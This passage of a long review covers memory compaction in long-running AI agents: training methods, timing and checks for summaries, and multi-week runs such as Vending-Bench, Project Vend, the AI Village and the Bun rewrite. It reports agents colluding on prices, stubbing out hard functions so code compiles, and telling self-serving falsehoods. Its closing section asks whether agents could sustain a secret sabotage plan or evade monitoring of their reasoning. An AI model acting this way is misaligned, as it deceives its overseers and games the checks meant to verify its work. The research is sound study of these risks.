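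The shape of the fitted curves does not show whether memory gets steadily worse during a run. Such a decline should raise the risk of failure towards the end. The curves show a falling risk, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce that even if the risk rose within each task. Repeated runs alone do not rule out memory as the cause of failure either, because agents that always fail at a particular task could be losing the same necessary detail each time.

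To isolate the effect of memory, researchers have to change it while keeping the model and the task the same. Salle and colleagues did this by varying how often agents compacted their context. Scoring each ability separately, as Serval did, could show more directly whether memory fails first. But a week of work would be about 17 times as long as his 400 steps, and current agents could use files and searches that his model lacked.

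## Training and checking methods that make compaction more reliable

Better summaries can improve an agent's results even if the model doing the work stays the same. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model GLM-4.7-Flash on software repair while different models wrote its summaries. It solved 49.0% of the tasks with the weakest summarizer and 55.5% with the best, although it needed only about one summary per task. Several recent methods aim for such gains through training, better timing, checks on each summary, or removing old text without summarizing it. Most of their tests involve only a few compactions per task.

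### Why ordinary training neglects summaries

Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt (a rollout), and training makes the choices in successful rollouts more likely. In the standard setup, a rollout ends when the context window is full. The model never writes a summary or continues from one, so the reward does not depend on how well it does either.

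Li and colleagues tested models on 200 software repairs from SWE-bench. Standard training raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 47.3% to 52.5% without compaction, but lowered it from 50.5% to 48.2% when compaction was switched on for the test. The larger GLM-4.5-Air gained 0.5 points from standard training without compaction and 2.7 points with it, so standard training can also improve scores when compaction is on.

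Allowing compaction during training is not enough if training adjusts only the agent's actions. In one version that did this, the summaries became shorter as training went on, whereas they became longer and more detailed when training also covered the summaries.

### Sharing the final reward with the summary

CompactionRL makes the summary part of the rollout:

1. The model works until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context window remain.
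2. The same model writes a summary, choosing its words in the same way as for any other output.
3. The harness restarts the model with the system prompt, the summary and the last two steps. This can happen up to three times.
4. A program checks the final result. Every segment of the rollout, whether it contains work or a summary, receives the same reward.

If a task fails because a summary omitted a file path, training makes similar summaries less likely. The method does not score the summaries separately, because a hand-designed score might not reflect what the agent needs later.

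Sharing the reward requires two corrections. The first is to give every token equal weight in training, because giving every segment equal weight would make rollouts with many compactions count too much. Without this correction, GLM-4.5-Air scored 60.0%, almost the same as before training, instead of 66.4%.

The second correction adjusts credit for a segment's distance from the final result. Reinforcement learning usually gives less credit to choices made long before the reward. If training handles each segment separately, an early summary appears to come just before the final result and gets too much credit. CompactionRL therefore multiplies the credit in each segment by (γλ)^N, where N is the number of trained tokens in later segments and γλ is slightly below 1. If γλ were 0.99995, for example, a summary with 20,000 trained tokens in later segments would keep 37% of its credit. Without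 this correction, GLM-4.5-Air scored 63.0%.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with compaction switched on. Terminal-Bench consists of 89 tasks in a command-line environment.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Standard, without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
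| With compaction, but only actions trained | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

CompactionRL gained 4.9 to 6.7 percentage points over the untrained models. On SWE-bench, most of the gain came from training the models to work from summaries, and training them to write summaries added less than two points. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all the gain came from training them to write summaries, but the gain was only four to six tasks.

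Claude Opus 5 rated the summaries 3.52 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.30 after standard training. In one case, a summary from the model with standard training presented an old database failure as current, although a later test had passed. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

Developers already use such training. Li and colleagues report that training for the open model GLM-5.2 includes CompactionRL, and Salle and colleagues note that Cursor trains its Composer model on rollouts that include the model's own summaries.

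### Crediting one summary among several

When all the summaries in a rollout share one reward, good and bad summaries receive the same reward. If the first summary is excellent but the third drops the solution, training penalizes both. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a separate signal for each summary, based on the idea that an agent should act as it would have acted with the history that the summary replaced.

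After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary. For each token of its following actions, the method compares the model's predictions given the summary with its predictions given the earlier history. The summary's distortion is

D = Σ KL(π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | history)).

Here π gives the model's next-token probabilities, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The sum covers all action tokens up to the next compaction or the end of the task. D is zero if the summary doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

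Training uses this comparison to reward summaries with low distortion and to make the agent's later actions more like those the model would have chosen with the history. The table shows what each signal contributed for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a context window of 32,000 tokens. BrowseComp-Plus is a version of the BrowseComp search test.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
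| None | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Final reward only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Final reward and summary signal | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Final reward and action signal | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| RECAP (all three) | 62.8% | 51.1% |

RECAP scored 22.1 points higher than the untrained model in search and 5.3 points higher in coding. Most of the gain in search came from the ordinary final reward, while most of the gain in coding came from the new signals. In search, RECAP scored 4.6 points higher than training with the final reward alone, but this advantage is uncertain because RECAP's score varied by about four points between test runs.

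The distortion measure covers only the period up to the next compaction. If a summary drops a rule that will matter next week, the agent's next actions may hardly change, so the omission adds almost nothing to the measured distortion. From the second compaction on, the working context begins with an earlier summary, so comparing a new summary with that context cannot reveal what the earlier one lost.

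### Letting the model choose when to compact

Compaction at a fixed number of tokens can interrupt an agent in the middle of a calculation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, let the model decide whether to compact, without additional training. At regular intervals, the harness prompts the model with a checklist for this decision. The model should compact if it has finished part of the task or is close to an answer, and wait if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must support its decision by quoting its history.

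The table shows average accuracy on three sets of search questions.

| Model | No compaction | Compaction at 30% of the window | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% | 54.7% | 59.2% |

Without the checklist, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 41.0% when it could compact at any time, no better than with the fixed threshold. The method, called SelfCompact, cost about half as much per question as running without compaction. According to the abstract, it is also much cheaper than compaction at fixed intervals, but in the search tests it cost slightly more for two of the three models.

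A mathematics test shows how much the timing of summaries can matter. Over 12 summaries at fixed intervals, Qwen3-4B changed its answer from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, though some of these changes might have happened without a summary. If the harness had skipped every summary when the current answer was right, accuracy would have been 52.9% instead of 41.4%, but no real agent can know for certain when its answer is right. SelfCompact reached 45.5%.

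### How well recent behaviour predicts harm

A harness could delay compaction if it could tell when a summary was likely to do harm. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested whether this harm can be predicted, using 590 compaction points recorded in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The agent, MiniMax-M3, worked on AppWorld tasks with a context window of only 4,096 tokens.

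At each point, Min and colleagues restored the state of the simulated apps and let the agent continue for up to five actions. They did this several times with the context from before the compaction and several times with the new summary, and counted the actions that failed or repeated an earlier call. Over the first three actions, the agent took an average of 0.35 more such actions with the summary than with the earlier context. It took more of them with the summary at 344 of the 590 points.

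In one case, the agent was going through payment requests. In four of five replays with the summary, it tried to use program variables that did not exist, then fetched a list it already had. It made neither mistake in the first three actions of any replay with the full history.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then tried to predict which compactions would be harmful, using what the agent had done beforehand, such as the functions it had called and its recent errors. Given one harmful and one harmless compaction, their best predictor identified the harmful one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a second set of replays from the same point identified it only 72% of the time, so much of the measured harm was due to chance.

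A simple rule based on two of these features avoided 21% of the harmful compactions while allowing 84% of all compactions. Skipping the same number at random would have avoided 16%. The rule did no better than chance at reducing the total number of failed and repeated actions. Skipping a compaction may also only postpone the harm.

These results do not contradict SelfCompact's gains, because the recorded data lacked the order of the agent's actions and the text of the summaries, whereas a model deciding for itself can read its whole context. But SelfCompact's tests measured final answers, so they do not show whether the model recognized which compactions would do harm.

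### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

In ordinary compaction, the agent waits for the summary and then works from it, so its later actions can't serve as an independent check for missing information. Slipstream, a system by Chen and colleagues, lets the agent continue with its full history while a second call writes the summary. The agent takes about two more steps in search tasks, or four in coding tasks, before the summary is ready. A model then checks the summary against those steps, rather than against the past as the source-judged filter described earlier does. The summary must support the same plan and contain the facts the steps relied on. If it doesn't, the harness repairs it before using it.

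In one coding task with ordinary compaction, the agent had to remove certain function calls from a.py and leave those in b.py alone. The summary instead contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. Given the full history, the correct next step was to leave b.py unchanged and start testing. Comparing the summary with that step could have revealed the error.

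Chen and colleagues tested Slipstream on two open models, with 9 billion and 36 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary compaction, it improved accuracy by 2.6 to 8.8 points in coding and 1.3 to 4.6 points in search, and shortened running times by 11% to 40%. Writing the summary in parallel without the check saved time but did not improve accuracy.

The check rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries in coding and 1.0% to 3.5% in search, but even a low rejection rate can affect many tasks when each run has several compactions. At a 7% rejection rate, for example, about 30% of runs with five compactions would include at least one repair.

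Slipstream checks only the agent's next few steps, so it misses errors that appear later. In coding, 12% of the compaction errors that affected the agent's behaviour did so only after the third step. If compaction dropped a rule about next week's release, the check would almost certainly miss the omission, because the rule would not affect what the agent does that soon.

### Removing marked episodes instead of summarizing

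*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes Context Window Lifecycle, a system that avoids summarizing the whole history. The agent marks the start and end of each episode of its work. An episode is either exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them. When the agent starts an action episode, it also names the explorations that episode depends on.

When the context exceeds a budget of 80,000 tokens, an ordinary program removes the oldest finished action episodes first, since their results are already in the files. It removes an exploration only after removing every action that depends on it. Within an episode, it deletes bulky material such as search results before smaller tool outputs, and it stops once the context fits the budget. It never deletes the user's messages.

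Deleting text cannot introduce false details, because no model rewrites the text. However, the agent writes a short description of each exploration when it finishes. This description can contain the same kinds of errors as other summaries, and it can remain after the program has deleted the original material. The system also depends on the agent marking episodes and dependencies correctly.

Salle and colleagues tested a simpler form of removal, replacing old tool outputs with a placeholder before an ordinary summary. On their paper-reproduction tasks, this did about as well as ordinary summaries alone.

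### The claim of indefinite operation

Semenov and Dorofeev claim that an agent using their system can work "indefinitely without coherence loss". Their main evidence is a test in which GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in a single session. Over five runs, it averaged 68.25%, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. On three other sets of tasks, the scores differed by at most three points.

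The tasks were independent, so the agent could forget the first 88 and still solve the last one. The result shows that information left over from earlier tasks did little harm, but not whether the agent kept the information a connected project would need.

The paper reports a session of more than 80 million tokens. That figure probably counts the context again at every call, in which case the amount of new history was far smaller. By that count, the agent in the illustration of a week's work would process 80 million tokens in about a day with a compaction threshold of 160,000 tokens.

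A smaller test did use connected tasks. GPT-5.4 made three or four related changes to each of three software projects, once with the new system and once with ordinary compaction. It completed the work on two of the projects with either method. On the third, the Linux kernel, the new system retained details that helped with the second task, while the agent using ordinary compaction had to look them up again. But in the fourth task, the agent using the new system got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator, and a person had to help it. The agent using ordinary compaction also had trouble with this step.

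The system also cannot run indefinitely if the user keeps sending messages, because it never deletes them and they eventually fill the budget. At 300 tokens each, about 270 messages would fill it. The results support using the system for long series of separate tasks, but not the claim that it stays coherent indefinitely on one project.

### What million-token windows change

The simplest way to make compactions less frequent is to use a larger context window. In the illustration, raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 900,000 tokens reduces compactions from about 45 a week to 7 or 8. The benefit depends on how well the model uses such a long context.

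A retrieval test called MRCR v2 hides eight very similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one, such as the fourth poem on a topic. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* gives these scores at about a million tokens for models available in spring 2026:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1% |
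| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% |

For comparison, CodingFleet gives GPT-5.4 a score of 86.0% at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Filling GPT-5.4's window would have cancelled much of the benefit of fewer compactions, at least for work that requires telling similar items apart. The problem is much smaller for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% on a similar test, mentioned earlier, suggests it can use most of its window for retrieval. These tests do not measure whether a model can combine hundreds of earlier decisions as well as it retrieves items.

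Salle and colleagues found that fewer compactions do not always improve the work of models with million-token windows. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, GPT-5.4 scored 6.4 points higher with compaction on a data-analysis test. The gain appeared at every task length, so it did not come only from keeping the window from filling up.

Cost is another reason to compact early. With the higher threshold, the agent in the illustration would process over five times as much text per call on average. Willison (2026) noted in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that Anthropic charged its standard rate for the whole window, while OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens.

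### Whether the gains last over many compactions

CompactionRL's evidence comes mostly from the first compaction. After training, GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench tasks when Li and colleagues allowed no compaction, 65.3% with at most one and 66.4% with at most three. Few tasks needed a second or third summary, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would perform after ten compactions.

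RECAP provides somewhat better evidence. Jiang and colleagues trained their model with at most three compactions per task, then tested it with a 16,000-token window and a total of 128,000 tokens, which allows about seven compactions. The model still answered at least 60% of the search questions correctly, and its advantage over a model trained with the final reward alone was larger than with longer windows.

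The replays measured only the harm added by each new compaction. Later replays compared a new summary with a context that already began with an old one, so any earlier losses affected both sides. Later compactions added fewer failed and repeated actions than first ones, but this doesn't show that repeated compaction becomes less harmful. When Min and colleagues compared whole tasks, performance fell more on tasks that needed more steps as the window shrank, which would be expected if damage accumulates.

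Short tests understate the value of an improvement that applies equally to every compaction. For example, raising a fact's chance of surviving each compaction from 98% to 99% raises its chance of surviving a week's 45 compactions from 40% to 64%. No published result for these methods shows whether the improvement applies equally over that many compactions.

Training on week-long runs would be expensive. CompactionRL trained GLM-4.5-Air on 11,092 rollouts averaging about 40,000 generated tokens each. If every rollout lasted a week, they would add up to more than 200 years of agent time. Developers will probably continue to train on much shorter tasks, which do little to teach the model to preserve information it will need only after dozens of compactions. Pinned rules and searchable logs remain safer for such information because they do not depend on a summarizer identifying it as important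 in advance.

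## What runs lasting days to months show

Almost all the experiments described so far ended within hours. Agents have also run shops, pursued shared goals and rewritten large programs over days or months. These longer runs show what agents can do with imperfect memory. They show less about what caused the results, because the people running them often changed the setup partway through and stepped in when something went wrong.

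### A simulated vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) was an early test of long-term coherence. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It ordered goods by email and told a second agent when to restock the machine. It saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, with no summary of the rest, but it could keep notes in a scratchpad, a table of named values and a searchable database. The longest runs covered 222 simulated days, but most took only five to ten hours of real time. No person intervened, and the agent received an automatic message to continue whenever it stopped using its tools.

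Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that broke down.

The breakdowns usually began with a false belief about a delivery. On the morning of the arrival date given in the supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods were already there, although they could arrive later in the day. Restocking then failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, saw that the daily fee continued, and reported the fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, then threatened the supplier with legal action every day. The worst run of o3-mini went wrong in the same way, and for about 1,300 later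 messages the model described tool calls instead of making them.

Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped trying for hundreds of messages, then found that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales.

### Whether the breakdowns followed a full context window

Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its 30,000-token context filled up. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full. If a growing input had caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped while the context was still filling. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude in their abstract that the breakdowns do not seem to stem from memory limits.

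The data do not support such a broad conclusion. The low correlation is due to one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the correlation for the other eight is 0.81. The higher figure doesn't show that a full context causes breakdowns either, since a model that does little on each simulated day will reach both dates later. But in this harness, the oldest text starts to drop out once the context is full. If lost information caused the breakdowns, sales should stop some time after that point, and for seven of the nine models they did. The comparison is therefore evidence against a growing input as the only cause, but it reveals little about the effect of losing old text.

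The records of individual runs are better evidence that memory was not the main problem. Agents misread delivery emails that were only days old and probably still in their context. GPT-4o mini also did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000. Notes were of limited use because the agents did not always read them. Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary to its scratchpad each day but never reread any of them.

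### A simulated year with newer models

The successor test, Vending-Bench 2, makes the business harder. It simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers and delays, and the score is averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent has notes and reminders, and the harness automatically trims its context to 69,000 tokens.

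Current models no longer collapse as Sonnet 3.5 did. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, in a version where it competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Competition changes prices and sales, so this figure can't be compared with the earlier ones. Progress has been uneven. The news tracker Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* page describes Claude Fable 5 as underperforming on the test and forming cartels to fix prices in most runs.

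Andon Labs, the company behind both tests, estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. Even the best agents earn far less, but forgetting is only one possible reason. They may also negotiate badly or choose poor products. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer business simulation, argues that final results show little about why an agent succeeds or fails. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Its bank balance would be the same whether it had forgotten the agreement or broken it on purpose.

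Running a shop is also an easy test of memory, because the stock, the cash and the inbox record most of what has happened. An agent that has forgotten last month can still see what to order today. The results still show that agents can pursue a simple, constant goal through thousands of messages with a fairly small context.

### A real shop with changing rules

In Anthropic's Project Vend, an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, while people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lasted a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Simon Willison's post *Project Vend* says the agent had a notes tool. The shop lost money, and at one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

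Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) report on the second phase describes a much better business. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Several of the changes moved information out of the agent's own notes and into ordinary business software:

- A customer database kept track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders.
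- The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss.
- A reminder tool let it schedule things to do later.
- A fixed procedure made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

Anthropic counts the procedures among its most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory. But the improvement can't be credited to better records alone, because the company also changed the model, the instructions and the search tools, with no clear boundary between phases, and its employees gradually lost interest in pressing for discounts.

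Claudius still came to hold false beliefs. During a vote on a name for a new "CEO" agent, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius believed this, then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that an employee named Mihir had won the post. The people overseeing the project had to retake control. A second agent was not a reliable safeguard. The eventual CEO agent, Seymour Cash, ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

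The two agents could also draw each other off task. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had been exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. In one message, an agent celebrated a stretch of 12 hours and 47 minutes. Each agent was replying to text much like its own, so these exchanges may be a form of the imitation seen in the goal-drift experiments. More forceful instructions eventually stopped them.

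Andon Labs has run similar shops elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Agents made all the business decisions, and people helped with orders and restocking for a fee.

### Goals of one to three weeks in the AI Village

In the AI Village, run by the research project AI Digest, agents from several companies share a chat and each have their own computer. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the Village grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 agents working eight hours a day, on goals that last one to three weeks.

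AI Village staff explain that, at each step, the harness shows the agent some basic instructions, a text the agent has written for itself, and the most recent events. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) adds that a session lasts about 40 actions, after which the harness prompts the agent to add to its text and starts a new session. The agent has to rewrite the text only when it exceeds a maximum length, and the harness rejects a rewrite shorter than about 7,500 characters. These two rules fit the evidence on rewriting, since the agent mostly appends instead of editing and cannot reduce its whole memory to a few lines.

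On day 419, in May 2026, staff asked the agents to spend the day improving their memories. The account of that day is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may contain errors but quotes the agents directly. Claude Opus 4.7 had sent the same feedback to a colleague twice, although its memory contained a rule to check for this. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". The harness puts the whole memory text in front of the agent at every step, so the agent failed to apply a rule it had, rather than losing the rule or failing to retrieve it.

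GPT-5.5 responded by writing a program that blocks a message until the agent fills in a short form designed to catch duplicates. Opus 4.7 moved seven essential rules into a file to read at the start of every session and put the stories behind them in a second file. Several agents cut their main memory to a few hundred words that pointed to files elsewhere. This saves space, but the agent must remember to open the files. The agents worked on this goal for only one day of about four hours, which was too short to show whether any of these changes helped.

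Other cases involve false or misleading entries:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that an attack was "still in effect" against its files and that it was completely blocked. The summary attributes the trouble to an ordinary disk fault. The wording suggests that the agent had carried the belief over from earlier, and the belief gave it a reason to stop trying.
- DeepSeek-V3.2 had confused dates three days earlier. It noticed this when reviewing its record and designed a check against it.
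- A stranger sent Claude Opus 4.5 a line of poetry and urged the agent to remember it. The agent stored it under the heading "CRITICAL", as an observer who followed the exchange describes in *The Best Lack All Conviction*. The entry was accurate, but its importance was invented.

The same writer noticed that the agents spent much of a week on file-format problems when their goal was to start a newsletter. The writer wondered whether the agents were too ready to treat messages from others as instructions.

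The clearest case of agents losing a plan dates from September 2025. AI Digest describes agents that had two weeks, with about 36 hours of running time, to design and carry out an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust. They collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then discovered that they had never built the different conditions they meant to compare. They had been busy recruiting participants and dealing with website errors, which they could do without those conditions. The account, again written by a model, does not trace the omission to a particular summary or note, so either poor planning or poor memory could explain it.

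AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports many self-serving falsehoods from 16 models that had each run for dozens to hundreds of hours. Staff looked for deliberate deception but found no stated intention to lie in any model's reasoning. Whatever their cause, the falsehoods enter the shared record, where other agents can read them as facts.

The Village has run for well over a year, but no goal lasts longer than about three weeks, and people choose many of the goals. It therefore shows that agents can keep operating for months with a text memory, but not that any of them can follow one plan for that long.

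### Eleven days on Bun

Large software projects have gone much better. Bun is a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript. In May 2026, agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at once, using a pre-release version of Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

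The project's guidance was kept in files, so no agent had to remember it. Sumner first discussed the translation with Claude for about three hours, and Claude wrote the results into a guide called PORTING.md. Agents then wrote a second file on how the program should manage each piece of memory, and Sumner read over both. The main work ran in loops in which one agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers started with a fresh context that included the change but not the first agent's reasoning, so they could not inherit its assumptions.

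The list of remaining work did not depend on anyone's notes either, because anyone could regenerate it by running the compiler or the tests again. An agent that loses its to-do list in a summary otherwise has to guess what it contained. Once the agents had translated everything, the Rust compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which a program divided among them. When the code compiled, the list became the failures in Bun's existing tests, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks on the Debian version alone. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did.

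For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed the loops when something went wrong. Within minutes of the start, agents sharing a folder were running commands that undid each other's uncommitted work, so he banned those commands. Later, the agents treated the instruction to make the code compile as permission to replace difficult functions with empty ones. A new rule for the reviewers stopped this within a few hours. The instruction was still in the agents' context, so they had misread it rather than forgotten it. Without a supervisor, the mistake could have spread through the whole program.

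The finished version passed every test on all six platforms but had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One resembles a forgotten plan. An agent set a storage limit to a temporary value of 64 and added a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, but no later phase did. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

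The comment was in the file the whole time, but the code compiled and passed its tests, and no step in the process searched for promised work that was unfinished. The duplicate messages in the AI Village had the same cause. An intention was stored, but nothing made an agent act on it at the right moment.

### Three and a half months on GitHub's Copilot

GitHub's project lasted longer. Over about 14.5 weeks, the company rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agents as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is the first-hand account. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project used around $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as saying that the same job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

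Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) notes that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the program to other software, and that no human read all of the new code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that automated tests supported the human review.

The agents delivered the new program in 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can inspect before accepting. Each replaced one component in the version already in use, and the team shipped 135 releases during the work. The pull requests averaged about 6,000 lines, so each was a task of hours or days. The overall plan covered months, but it was mostly a list of components, and the code showed which ones were still in the old language. An error in one component could also show up in the next release instead of at the end of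 the project.

Both projects were translations, which makes them unusually easy to check. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program serves as a complete specification, although agents tend to miss behaviour that is only implicit in it. New products lack this reference, and their requirements change through trial and error. Much of the plan for a new product consists of reasons and preferences that an agent cannot recover by running a compiler.

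### Progress files, task lists and fresh sessions

These projects suggest a common design for long-running agents. A guide holds the lasting decisions, a task list comes from files or tests, and each task starts in a fresh session that reads only what it needs, so the agent has little history to compact. *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* describes another example, in which one engineer used more than 800 separate sessions over about a week to rebuild most of the web framework Next.js. The rebuild cost about $1,100 and relied on more than 2,000 tests. The engineer stresses that the method works much worse without preconditions such as a thoroughly specified target.

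OpenAI chose the same kind of task to demonstrate long projects with Codex. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes an engineer asking Codex to translate an existing tool into Rust with full compatibility.

Developers have also repaired compaction itself. *The codex-rs Architecture* (2026) describes a fix to Codex after repeatedly summarizing earlier summaries had made long sessions worse. This is a rare report of such damage in a product, although it gives no measurements. Tirmazi and colleagues still list Codex among the harnesses that carry summaries forward, so the fix may not have ended the practice.

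It is less clear how much the file-based design gains over plain compaction, because nobody rewrote Bun or the Copilot program a second time with one agent relying on its own summaries. The experiments with interrupted tasks support the design indirectly, since restoring the files preserved most of an agent's progress in coding. The design also shifts risk to whoever divides the work. A mistake in the guide is passed on to every new session, and a task left off the list won't get done.

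### How few long runs had controls

To find out what memory contributes, researchers need several runs that differ only in their memory. The table shows how close the cases in this section come to meeting that requirement, and includes the simulated island from the discussion of false entries for comparison.

| Case | Real duration | What the people running it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | 5 to 10 hours | Models, and three context sizes for one model, with five runs each |
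| Simulated island | 30 hours | The same agent with and without a false belief in its notes |
| Bun | 11 days | Nothing, a single project |
| AI Village goals | up to about 3 weeks | Different models in one shared setting |
| GitHub's rewrite | 14.5 weeks | Nothing, a single project |
| Project Vend | several months | Successive setups that differed in many ways |

Two other studies ran for about two weeks. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent that time trying to break agents that had persistent storage, so the study shows weaknesses under attack but not how memory decays in normal work. The podcast episode *Five Identical Worlds, One Swapped Model* (2026) discusses a controlled experiment in which identical simulated worlds ran for 15 days with different models. Of the cases here, only this experiment lasted more than a week and held the setup constant, but it varied the model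 rather than the memory.

Cost is one obstacle. At list prices, the agents' work on Bun came to about $165,000, so repeating a project of that size five times under each of two memory arrangements would cost about $1.65 million. A supervisor who intervenes daily would also make the runs differ in ways other than the memory arrangement. The method from the island is much cheaper. Researchers could save an agent's complete state after several weeks of work, change or restore one part of its memory, and compare short continuations from that point.

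## Whether degraded memory prevents a plan from lasting for weeks

The evidence on degraded state suggests an argument that agents cannot follow one plan for weeks:

1. A plan that lasts for weeks has to be carried in stored text.
2. Stored text degrades faster than the agent repairs it.
3. The damage reaches the parts that the plan depends on.
4. Therefore, agents cannot hold a coherent plan for weeks.

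The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true of the same plan. The argument mostly does not apply to software projects, but all three premises may be true of a secret attempt to win over the people in an institution.

### Whether a plan has to be stored as text

Even a million-token window holds only about a day of history for the agent in the earlier illustration. In the third week, the agent can therefore act on a decision from the first week only if a summary, note or file preserves it, or if the agent can arrive at the same decision again.

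In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably too weak at reasoning without visible text to "frequently and consistently rederive a complex plan for sabotage" without giving itself away. When the company monitored the model's written reasoning or turned that reasoning off, the model did too poorly on sabotage tasks to routinely avoid detection.

An agent with nothing to hide can work out its plan again in plain text, and agents already do. Min and Chen's agents solved most of their tasks even though few of their intentions carried over from one summary to the next. The agents that translated Bun had even less to remember, because the compiler and the tests listed the remaining work.

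A stable disposition can also take the place of a stored plan. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly similar to a motive to do well in training and evaluation. An agent with this motive would have the same reason to cheat on a test in the third week as in the first, even if it remembered no scheme. Its actions would serve one end for as long as it ran, but they would form a coherent plan only if later steps built on earlier ones.

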